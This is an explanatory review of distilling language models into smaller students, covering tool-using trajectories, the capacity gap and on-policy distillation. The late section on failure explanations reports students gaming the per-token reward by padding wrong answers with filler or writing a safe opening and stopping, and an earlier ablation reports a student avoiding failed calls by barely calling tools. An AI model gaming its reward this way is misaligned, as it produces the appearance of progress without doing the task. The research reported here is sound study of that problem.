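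The students in this study never gained the ability to reason well, so it found only the habit of thinking aloud in their weights. The habit's location is also uncertain, because removing random directions of equal strength from within the training's changes often had nearly as large an effect. For one teacher pair, it left only 4% of the reflective words. Like the shuffling experiment, the study shows that a student can acquire a reasoning model's manner without its reasoning ability.

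### Trajectories with search and code

Asked what $100 invested in Apple shares in 2010 would have been worth in 2020, a large model may remember the prices and do the arithmetic correctly. A small model trained on that written reasoning may learn the numbers for Apple but will have to invent them for the next company. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* to show the limits of such training. They instead trained small models to look up the price and run the calculation.

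Their teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, worked in cycles. It wrote a thought, then an action in the form of Python code, which could include a search of Wikipedia, and then received an observation, the result of running the code. Kang and colleagues collected one trajectory for each of 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, discarded those with wrong answers, and trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on the rest. The loss covers only the text that the teacher wrote:

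loss = −Σ log q(thoughtₜ, actionₜ | question, all earlier thoughts, actions and observations)

The observations stay in the context, so the student learns to respond to them, but it is not trained to produce them. If it were, it might learn to make up search results instead of waiting for real ones.

Kang and colleagues made two additions to this method. The first improves the teacher's trajectories. On the MATH test, the teacher solved 79.2% of the problems when it reasoned in words but only 69.2% as an agent. When reasoning in words, it tended to begin by working out what the problem required, but as an agent it tended to start straight away with something like "I will calculate the sum". They therefore had the teacher write the first step of an ordinary solution, then used that step as the start of the agent's first thought and let the agent continue from there. They call this a first-thought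 prefix. The student doesn't need the prefix when it is in use, because it has learned from trajectories that already begin well.

The second addition helps the student after training. Small models often write code that doesn't run, so at each step the student writes eight candidate thoughts and actions. The harness runs them all, drops those that cause errors, and picks an action whose result is the most common among the rest. This takes more computation with every use and needs nothing more from the teacher.

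The table gives average scores over eight tests, four factual and four mathematical. As an agent, the teacher averaged 46.0%.

| Student | Untaught, in words | Untaught, as agent | Trained on traces | Trained on trajectories | With first-thought prefix | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.0 | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 20.3 | 7.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
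| 3B | 29.2 | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.2 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |

With both additions, each student scored at least as high as the next larger student trained on traces. Before training, the three smaller models could hardly write a usable action and scored higher when they reasoned in words, so the gain looks largest when each student is compared with its own earlier attempts as an agent. Measured from the higher of its two starting scores, the 3-billion-parameter student closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher when trained on trajectories alone, and a little under half with both additions. Training on ordinary traces did little for any of the students. These traces were short solutions from a model without R1's kind of training, and the students had already practiced that style of mathematics.

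### The teacher's tool use as a reward

A student that copies a teacher's trajectories sees only the situations the teacher encountered. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *MENTOR* that it may therefore learn the surface patterns of tool use without the strategy behind them. They found that access to tools improved performance by 20.31% for large models and 9.67% for small ones. Small models chose different tools from large ones and made more failed calls.

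In their method, also called MENTOR, the student learns by reinforcement learning, and the teacher's trajectory is used to score its attempts. The student tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more probable. The score has three parts:

reward = w₁ × correct answer + w₂ × same tools as the teacher + w₃ × no failed calls

Each part is 1 or 0, and the weights w set their relative importance. The second part is 1 only if the student's set of tool calls matches the teacher's exactly. Only this part adds information from the teacher. The first part compares the student's answer with the teacher's, but Choi and colleagues kept only trajectories in which the teacher's answer was the known correct one, so the comparison is equivalent to checking the student's answer against the known one.

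They trained four small Qwen models on mathematics with a Python tool, using a teacher with 235 billion weights. The student with 7 billion weights averaged 21.5% on six mathematics tests before training, 22.8% after fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories, 25.4% with a reward for correct answers only, and 27.9% with MENTOR. The teacher averaged 47.5% on the same tests, so MENTOR closed about a quarter of the gap between student and teacher. The researchers then gave the student factual questions and a search tool it had never used in training. It scored 12.2% without any training, 13.7% after fine-tuning and 21.2% with MENTOR. Stronger students gained less. Qwen3 8B's score on the factual questions rose only from 34.0% to 34.7%, and on a general test of tool use, a reward for correct answers alone did slightly better than MENTOR.

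Choi and colleagues also switched off parts of the reward for the 7-billion-weight student. Without the part for matching the teacher's tools, its mathematics score hardly changed (27.8%), but its score on the factual questions fell from 21.2% to 8.4%, because the student had learned to avoid failed calls by making few calls. On this evidence, the teacher contributed almost nothing to the student's mathematics but kept the student using tools, which helped only later, when it needed a search tool to answer the factual questions.

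Fine-tuning on trajectories did well in Kang and colleagues' tests, where students met new questions with the same tools they had trained on. It did poorly in Choi and colleagues' test, where the student had to work with a new tool. Copying may be enough when the tools stay the same but too narrow when they change. Unlike copying, MENTOR requires the student to already be able to use tools to some extent, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen things that the student sometimes does. Choi and colleagues suggest starting weaker students on trajectories and moving to rewards afterwards.

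### Computing and looking up instead of remembering

A small model can store fewer facts than a large one and makes more mistakes in long calculations. If it learns to write `127 * 348` as code, it doesn't need to do the multiplication itself, and the same line works for any other two numbers. Similarly, one way of searching for a share price works for every company in the index. The training data then only has to teach a short procedure that stays the same across questions. The student writes new code for each question, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had a ready-made puzzle solver.

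The results by task support this. Kang and colleagues' 3-billion-weight student, trained on trajectories without either addition, scored 48.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts, compared with 26.8% for the student trained on traces. On GSM-Hard, which consists of school word problems with large numbers, it scored 64.2% compared with 56.8%. The benefit comes partly from having the documents and partly from choosing what to search for. When the researchers gave documents from a single search to the trace-trained student before it began reasoning, its HotpotQA score rose to 40.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require three facts, the documents lowered its score from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the student trained on trajectories scored 13.0%. A single search at the start must cover every fact the question requires, whereas an agent can use each result to choose its next search, for example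 by searching for Lyon after reading that a film's director was born there.

Using tools also doesn't have to make answers much longer. In mathematics, the 3-billion-weight agent wrote slightly fewer tokens than the student trained on traces, because a loop in code replaces many lines of repeated calculation. On factual questions, the agent wrote more because it searched several times.

On MATH, however, the same agent scored 54.0%, compared with 61.8% for the trace-trained student, and reached only 60.2% with both additions. It did particularly badly on some precalculus problems that depend on a property of trigonometric functions and require little computation. The student still has to decide when to use a tool. Smaller agents searched less often than larger ones and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it did not contain the answer. The first-thought prefix made this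 worse in some cases, because a student that begins by reasoning in words may state a fact from memory when it should have looked it up.

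## Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

In a number of experiments, students learned less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It means that the highest-scoring teacher available may not be the best choice for a developer training a small model.

A stronger teacher is right more often and so supplies better material. The argument for expecting a gap is that this material is also harder to imitate, because the solutions are longer or the probabilities reflect finer distinctions, and that a small student cannot fit it well. If the harm from poor imitation grows faster than the benefit from better answers, a middling teacher will produce the best student. Most of the disagreement is about whether the harm does grow faster. A small student may struggle with a strong teacher's work and still learn more from it than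 from a weaker teacher's.

### Image classifiers and teacher assistants

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, used soft targets from different teachers to train the same 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In a second version, they stopped distillation partway and finished training on the correct labels alone. The table gives error rates in percent.

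| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error, full distillation | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24 | – |
| 18 layers | 30.24 | 30.57 | 29.01 |
| 34 layers | 26.70 | 30.79 | 29.16 |
| 50 layers | 23.85 | 30.95 | 29.35 |

The more accurate the teacher was, the slightly less accurate its student was, and with full distillation every student did worse than the student trained without a teacher. Stopping early made distillation worthwhile, but the weakest teacher still produced the best student.

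A student might copy a strong teacher well but gain nothing from it, or it might fail to copy the teacher. Cho and Hariharan found signs of a failure to copy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, one student disagreed with a moderately larger teacher on 4.05% of the test images and with a much larger one on 4.81%. On another dataset, stopping a 50-layer teacher's training early raised the teacher's error rate from 23.9% to 27.0% but lowered its student's from 29.35% to 29.05%. These effects on the student are only a few tenths of a point, but the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where they ran each experiment five times.

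*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy in which the large teacher trains a network of intermediate size, the teacher assistant, which then trains the student. On CIFAR-10, a two-layer student reached 70.16% accuracy without a teacher, 72.57% with a ten-layer teacher and 73.51% through a four-layer assistant. In each of five such comparisons, the assistant added 0.3 to 0.9 points over direct training by the teacher. It worked best when its accuracy, rather than its number of layers, was about halfway between the teacher's and the student's.

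Cho and Hariharan also used a medium network as an intermediate step and saw no benefit. Their small network had an error rate of 7.98% when it learned directly from a large network and 8.04% when it learned through a medium one. It did best, at 7.61%, with a medium network that had never learned from the large one. The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the best test accuracy from 120 tuning trials, and picking the best result can account for part of a gain below one point. A developer who already has a good medium-sized model might as well use it as the teacher.

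### Distillation scaling laws

For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford distilled language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, using soft targets, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts a student's loss, meaning its error at predicting the next token of ordinary text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

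L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's losses. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text, N is the student's number of weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are positive constants. Everything after the plus sign is how far the student falls short of the teacher. This gap shrinks when the student is bigger or trains on more text, and grows when the teacher improves.

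Suppose a better teacher lowers the teacher's loss, L_T, from 2.4 to 2.2, but the student's shortfall relative to the teacher grows from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's loss then rises from 2.50 to 2.55, an example of the capacity gap. If the shortfall had grown only to 0.20, the student's loss would have fallen to 2.40.

In these experiments, a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The ImageNet results fit this, since the 50-layer teacher with 27.0% error and the 34-layer teacher with 26.7% error produced nearly equal students. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size, and tested this on students made by pruning their teachers. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, this rule is a special case that holds when every teacher is trained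 the ideal amount for its size. In general, larger students benefit from teachers with a lower loss.

The formula also predicts when distillation is worth doing. With enough text and computation, ordinary training always catches up with distillation. If a developer has to train a teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary training gives the better model even before that point. All of this applies to models that learn to predict text from scratch, not to finished models that a developer fine-tunes on reasoning traces.

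### Small students and strong reasoners

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) looked for a capacity gap in training on traces. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion weights as teachers. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

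| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
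| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better with short traces, and larger ones with long traces. Teacher size had a weaker effect, and only the students with 0.5 and 1 billion weights did clearly better with the small teacher. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer can move an average by half a point or more. Several of the smaller differences in the table may therefore be noise.

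The 3-billion-weight Qwen student wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer after training on long traces and about 580 after training on short ones. In one example it repeated the same thoughts and never stopped. Size was probably not the only obstacle. A 1.5-billion-weight model that specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, and Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek's student of that size did well on long traces, but it also started from a mathematics model and learned from far more samples than the few thousand Li and colleagues used.

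Li and colleagues also tried mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. The 3-billion-weight Qwen student trained on this mix averaged 45.9, better than with either kind alone.

### A comparison with the untrained student

The table omits the students' scores before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase measured them in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (April 2026), using the earlier study's Qwen students and its published data and code. In most configurations, the students scored higher in mathematics before distillation than after it, so the earlier comparison had mostly shown which traces lowered their scores least.

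This also changes how to interpret the results from mixed traces. Li and colleagues had trained on the mixture in larger batches, so those students got a tenth as many weight updates as the others and had less chance to get worse. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight student on only the 72-billion-weight teacher's traces, in equally large batches, it matched or beat the student trained on the mixture.

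They also objected that Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. That is a fair way to isolate the quality of the traces, but it discards the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which a developer would want. Their other objection was that some students were larger than their teachers, which defeats the purpose if the aim is a cheaper model.

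Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own test on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks such as sorting words, closing brackets and tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. They picked 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, kept every trace with a correct answer, and used only students smaller than their teachers. These are the averages over the 15 tasks:

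| Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

The scores before training cover all the questions in each task, while the other scores cover only the test questions. Distillation clearly helped on average, but some students got worse at ordering puzzles like the one with the five books.

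One sign of a capacity gap is that the less capable teacher produces the better student at the smallest student sizes but loses its lead as the students grow. This pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation reliably helped when the teachers differed in size, and in 2 of 10 when they differed in trace length.

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate. That is a reasonable summary of the averages, but 8 of 11 is a majority, and the smallest student scored four points higher with the smaller teacher. Students with at least 1.5 billion weights scored about two points higher with the larger teacher.

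The result for trace length is harder to interpret. The two teachers were about equally accurate on these tasks, so neither was the stronger one. The "long" traces also weren't very long, judging by the students trained on them, who wrote only about 340 to 450 tokens per answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

Most of the results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. The researchers argue that noise would tend to hide a capacity gap rather than create one, but chance alone would put the weaker teacher ahead at the smallest size in about half of the tasks. They repeated the training with three random seeds on four tasks and found no consistent gap. But they chose tasks that had shown no gap or no reliable benefit from distillation, so the eight positive cases remain unchecked.

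Their most useful finding concerns why a stronger teacher helps. On the bracket task, the 72-billion-weight teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the 14-billion-weight one solved 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both sets of students trained only on the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points. With the same restriction across all 15 tasks, the smaller teacher's students scored slightly higher, at 65.7% against 64.3%. The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Each trace from a stronger teacher may be no better for a small student, but the stronger teacher can supply more traces.

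### Measuring the fit between a trace and a student

A teacher can also be stronger for one part of a task than for another. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to summarize and label news articles. A reasoning teacher with 8 billion weights improved the student's summaries, closing 58% of the gap, while an ordinary teacher of the same size did not. A much larger teacher, in a commercial service that also generated extra training data, made the student's use of labels more varied. On 22 short articles, the ordinary teacher's students made up less than the reasoning teacher's, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. A stronger teacher may not be better in other channels either, since a mismatch in thinking patterns between teacher and student can spoil training on the student's own attempts, and the strongest model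 may not write the most useful skill file.

A developer could instead test whether a particular student can use a particular trace. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, proposed such a test in September 2026 and called it prefix recovery. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct trace and have it write the rest, four times for each length:

recovery = correct completions / 12

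In the bookshelf puzzle, the student might see that green is fourth and that brown stands between white and orange, and then have to place the remaining books. If it usually succeeds, the trace is not too hard for it. If it succeeds only after seeing 75% of the trace, the difficulty is probably in an earlier step.

On the same 1,000 traces, average recovery was 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion weights, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Half of the traces had looked difficult for the smallest student, which completed them 48.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the largest. A correct trace can therefore be usable for one student and nearly useless for another, as the capacity-gap argument assumes.

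Li, Guo and colleagues used the measure to predict when matching the teacher's full probabilities with reverse KL would help. This matching improved the two smallest students by 2.4 to 4.3 points on mathematics and programming tests and did little for larger ones. They used a single seed and one family of models, and they trained the larger students only through adapters, so size may not explain the whole difference. They also did not test whether choosing a teacher by recovery produces a better student. High recovery can also mean that the student could already solve the problem unaided, in which case it would learn little. It would make sense to compare recovery with the student's success when none of the trace is shown.

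Low recovery need not rule out a strong teacher, since its traces can be rewritten. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained on 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with abandoned attempts to students trained on 10,000 without them. The students trained on the cleaner traces generally scored higher and wrote shorter answers, although cleaner traces may also come from easier problems. The researchers then trained a separate model to rewrite the messy traces. They rewarded this model for text that was predictable to the student and still led to the original answer, and gave no reward if an abandoned attempt remained. Students trained on the rewritten traces did better than those trained on the originals.

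### What to check, and in what order

The first step is to test the student before distillation, using questions held back from training and a few worked examples in the prompt. The candidate teachers should be given the same test. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest distilling when the teachers lead by more than 30 points. That threshold comes from one collection of tasks, but checking it requires no training. On three tasks where the lead was just below 30 points, distillation was unreliable, and a 7-billion-weight student's score for counting objects fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

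If the teacher's lead over the student is large, the next step is a trial run with one teacher, comparing the student's scores before and after. A fair comparison also includes the original student with examples in its prompt, since Chaganti's distilled student beat the same model prompted that way by only 4.9 points on summaries.

Comparing teachers is worthwhile only after distillation has shown a benefit. A developer should keep all of each teacher's correct traces and count them. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the stronger teacher's advantage became decisive when it supplied about 1.3 times as many correct traces as the weaker one, though this figure comes from two tasks. If the counts are close and the student has a billion weights or fewer, a weaker teacher is also worth trying, with the same number of weight updates and more than one random seed. Shorter traces may also suit a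 student whose answers have a length limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, the 7-billion-weight student scored 81.0% after learning from the short-trace teacher and 78.7% after learning from the long-trace one.

If the student still falls well short, the developer can measure prefix recovery on a sample of traces to help find out why. The developer can rewrite the traces or break them into smaller steps where recovery is low. If recovery is high throughout, the student probably needs harder problems or knowledge that the traces don't contain.

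## Scoring the weaker model's own attempts

A student that trains only on a teacher's traces gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, and it is more likely to make one in a longer answer. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, a 100-step answer has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares training on a stronger model's outputs to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token, like a coach rating every move.

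### One training step

Each round begins with the current student answering a batch of questions. The teacher processes each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to every token at that point. Software compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student's weights, and the updated student answers the next batch. The usual measure is reverse KL, which weights each disagreement by the student's own probabilities. It comes in three forms, where q is the student's probability at one position and p is the teacher's:

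full-vocabulary loss = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)], over every token v in the vocabulary

top-k loss = Σ q̄(v) log [q̄(v) / p̄(v)], over the student's k most probable tokens

sampled-token loss = log q(y) − log p(y), for the token y that the student wrote

The bars mean that the probabilities have been rescaled to add up to 1 over the k tokens.

Suppose that a student working on the bookshelf puzzle has correctly put white first and green fourth, and is about to name the second book. (Brown is correct.)

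| Next token | Student | Teacher | Sampled-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| brown | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.85 |
| gray | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The full-vocabulary loss is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.41. The sampled-token loss varies by attempt and is never 0.41 on a single one, but it averages about 0.41 because the student writes orange 60% of the time, brown 30% and gray 10%. The top-2 loss is 0.45 because it ignores gray. When the student writes orange, training makes orange less likely at this point, whereas brown has a negative loss, so writing it makes it more likely.

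Once the student has written a wrong word, such as "orange", the teacher scores the remaining tokens as continuations of that mistake. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases most heavily. It gave the wrong final answer no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

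Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared versions of the loss in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (April 2026). The sampled-token form did about as well as top-k with k at 4, 16 or 64, though training was smoother at 16 and 64. Only top-1 was clearly worse. It always scores the student's most likely token, whereas sampling covers the other likely tokens over time. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek chose the full vocabulary for its V4 models because single-token estimates vary a lot and can make training unstable. But Yu, Li and colleagues warn in *DOPD* (2026) that a student trained on the full vocabulary may fit the noise in the teacher's probabilities for very unlikely tokens.

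The method also works for agents. In *SAIL* (2026), a system for scientific tasks, the student calls tools itself, and the teacher scores the student's text with the tool results in its context. The loss excludes those results, as in Kang and colleagues' training on trajectories.

### From one teacher to twelve

Two papers brought on-policy distillation to large language models. MiniLLM (2023) minimized reverse KL with methods from reinforcement learning, so that the student would not spread its probability over text that is unlikely under the teacher. GKD, published at about the same time, allowed training on any mixture of student-written and fixed text, with several measures of divergence.

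On-policy distillation became widely known through Alibaba's Qwen3 models in 2025. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on text from teacher models. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with the same base model, which reached 60% after training on 400,000 traces and 70% after about 150 further updates on its own attempts.

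In another of the lab's experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The student nearly matched the teacher after 5,120 attempts at one calculus question. A single question can't contain much mathematics, so the student must already have had most of the ability.

Several developers have used the method to combine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. A single student then trains on its own attempts, with the experts as teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process and reports that the student matched or beat the best teacher in most domains. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion weights each. Each question goes to only one teacher, and the system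 swaps teachers in and out of the processors because they don't all fit at once. In systems like these, the teachers are typically the same size as the student, and each is stronger than the student only in its own domain.

When a student model has several teachers, its training has to be divided among them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, found that disagreement between student and teacher is a poor guide to what the student still lacks, and so to where it should train hardest. They started from a merged model, made by adding together the changes that training had made to each specialist's weights. In mathematics, the student's estimated score was at least as high as the teacher's at 170 of 200 recorded steps, although their probabilities still differed. Merging alone had raised the average score on six tests from 24.9 to 31.5, about as much as their full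 on-policy method did when it started from the unmerged model. Combining merging with the on-policy method raised the average to 32.2.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, question whether on-policy training is needed. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' successful traces, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. For a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning recovered 98.2% of the specialists' gains on a mixed set of tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. On three agent tasks, the figures were 99.0% and 99.3%. They reran four published comparisons, and the on-policy advantage shrank in each. In one, the published scores were 28.8% for fine-tuning and 63.1% for on-policy distillation. With better tuning and only successful traces, the scores rose to 75.2% and 78.0%,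 though some details of the setup also differed.

This weakens the case for on-policy training when the teacher and student started as the same model. The teacher's text is then already close to what the student would write, so the student's own attempts probably add few unfamiliar situations. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered more of the teachers' gains even when the teachers were larger and less similar to the student. When a student with 1.7 billion weights learned from specialists with 8 billion, fine-tuning recovered 92.5% of the specialists' gains on the mixed tasks, compared with 77.4% for on-policy distillation. On the agent tasks, the figures were 99.3% and 73.3%. But on tasks outside the agent training, the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points, while the on-policy student lost 3.3.

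### Compatible thinking and new abilities

Li and colleagues investigated why a stronger teacher sometimes doesn't improve its student. They concluded that a teacher helps only if its way of thinking is compatible with the student's and it has abilities the student lacks.

To test compatibility, Li and colleagues trained the same student, the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 base model, with each of two 4-billion-weight teachers. The first was the standard Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off, and the second was the 4-billion-weight base model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The teachers' scores were broadly similar, but the student learned more from the second. Li and colleagues attribute this to token overlap, the share of the student's 16 most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's 16 most likely. The second teacher's overlap with the student was higher at the start.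 The first teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's scores did not.

To test for new abilities, Li and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces as the student. A 7-billion-weight model with the same training was a poor teacher, but a version that had also been through reinforcement learning was much better. The same held for a pair of Qwen3 teachers. Li and colleagues infer that the student and the first teacher had learned the same things from the same data, and that the teacher scored higher because it fit that data more closely. They did not measure new abilities separately, so a developer can only guess from a teacher's training history whether it has any.

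Li and colleagues also ran distillation in reverse, training a stronger student on a weaker teacher. The student was JustRL, which is the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model after further reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model before that training. JustRL fell back almost exactly to its earlier scores. They then replaced the teacher with the model's 7-billion-weight sibling, which scored slightly higher than JustRL, and JustRL fell to about the same level along nearly the same path. Distillation had moved the student towards the teacher's habits, whether or not those habits gave better answers than its own. The larger teacher's habits, at least on the student's text, were almost the same as those of the small model that JustRL had improved on.

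In the opposite direction, with JustRL as the teacher, the original 1.5-billion-weight model recovered more than 80% of the gap. Token overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91%. With the 7-billion-weight sibling as the teacher, overlap stayed flat and the student did not improve. Li and colleagues think successful training reinforces itself, because once a token is likely for both models, training can move more probability onto it and away from tokens that are unlikely for the teacher.

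They propose two remedies for a poor match:

- **Start with the teacher's text.** They fine-tuned the base Qwen3 student on 200,000 answers from the standard Qwen3 teacher, and only then had it train on its own attempts. It began with much higher overlap and ended with better scores than a student that skipped the first stage. The comparison is somewhat generous, since the other student never got those 200,000 answers or an equal amount of extra training.
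- **Use the teacher's own training questions.** Even changing the wording of the instruction helped. The student did better when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, as it had in JustRL's training, than when it asked for a line beginning with "Answer:". Using the same questions helped too, but it made the student's answers less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in others.

Neither remedy addresses the length of the attempt. Li and colleagues trained the same student with limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens per answer, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. With limits of 10,000 or more, training eventually became unstable. With the longest limit, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning. Li and colleagues also cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's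 after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 0.02 higher after 16,000.

Part of this decline may be because little of the solution was left to change. But it also suggests that the teacher gives less useful guidance when it has to continue from text it would never have written. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts, so the teacher, rather than the student, has to deal with unfamiliar text. That could be a serious problem for agents, whose runs are often far longer than a mathematics solution.

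### Other explanations for failure

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the strongest of four teachers produced the worst results. The student was again the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 base model. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with extra reinforcement learning, itself averaged 65.4% on seven mathematics tests. The best results came from a 1.7-billion-weight teacher with the same kind of training, which itself averaged 50.2%.

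The teachers' different origins may explain why this result looks like the reverse of Li and colleagues', in which a 4-billion-weight teacher trained by reinforcement learning did well with the same student. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, so their teacher probably kept much of the base student's way of writing. Wang and colleagues applied it to a model that had already been through Qwen's full post-training, which took it further from the student. This fits the idea that compatibility matters and that reinforcement learning by itself makes a teacher neither good nor bad. The studies also used different questions and limits on answer length (about 7,000 tokens in one and 16,000 in the other), so the teacher's origin may not be the whole explanation.

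The failure may also be smaller than it first appears. The strongest teacher's student stays near 2% on AIME 2025 in the training curves, but a student with the same teacher and method scores 13.5% in the table of final results, which is hard to reconcile. With the plain method, the two students averaged 26.7% and 28.1% over the seven tests, up from 4.5% before training.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the base student with the post-trained Qwen3 model of the same size, and the ranking flipped, again by a modest margin. Over four competition tests, the student averaged 34.4% with the larger teacher and 33.4% with the smaller one.

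Their explanation is that a badly matched teacher's scores can point the wrong way. They measured

informativeness = average score of correct attempts − average score of incorrect attempts

where an attempt's score is the average of log p − log q over its tokens. For the strongest teacher this was negative, so its probabilities favored the student's wrong answers over its right ones. Li and colleagues, however, found that their failing teacher usually gave correct attempts the higher score, and did so about as reliably as the successful one. A misleading signal therefore can't explain every failure. Li and colleagues suspect that the failing teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

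Wang and colleagues also found that a student can improve its score without improving its answers. If a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average score of −1, adding 900 tokens of filler that score zero raises the average to −0.1. Other students learned to write a safe opening and stop. Thinking Machines Lab had called reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behavior the teacher considers likely. That may be true of each token, but an average also depends on the number of tokens. Limiting extreme scores reduced the problem. With the smaller teacher, compressing the scores logarithmically raised the base student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%.

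Students trained on their own attempts clearly beat the base model when each had up to 64 tries at a problem, but the base model caught up when each had as many as 1,024. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method helps a student find solutions it could already reach. This can still fit Li and colleagues' requirement that the teacher have something new, if "new" means something the student rarely does unprompted.

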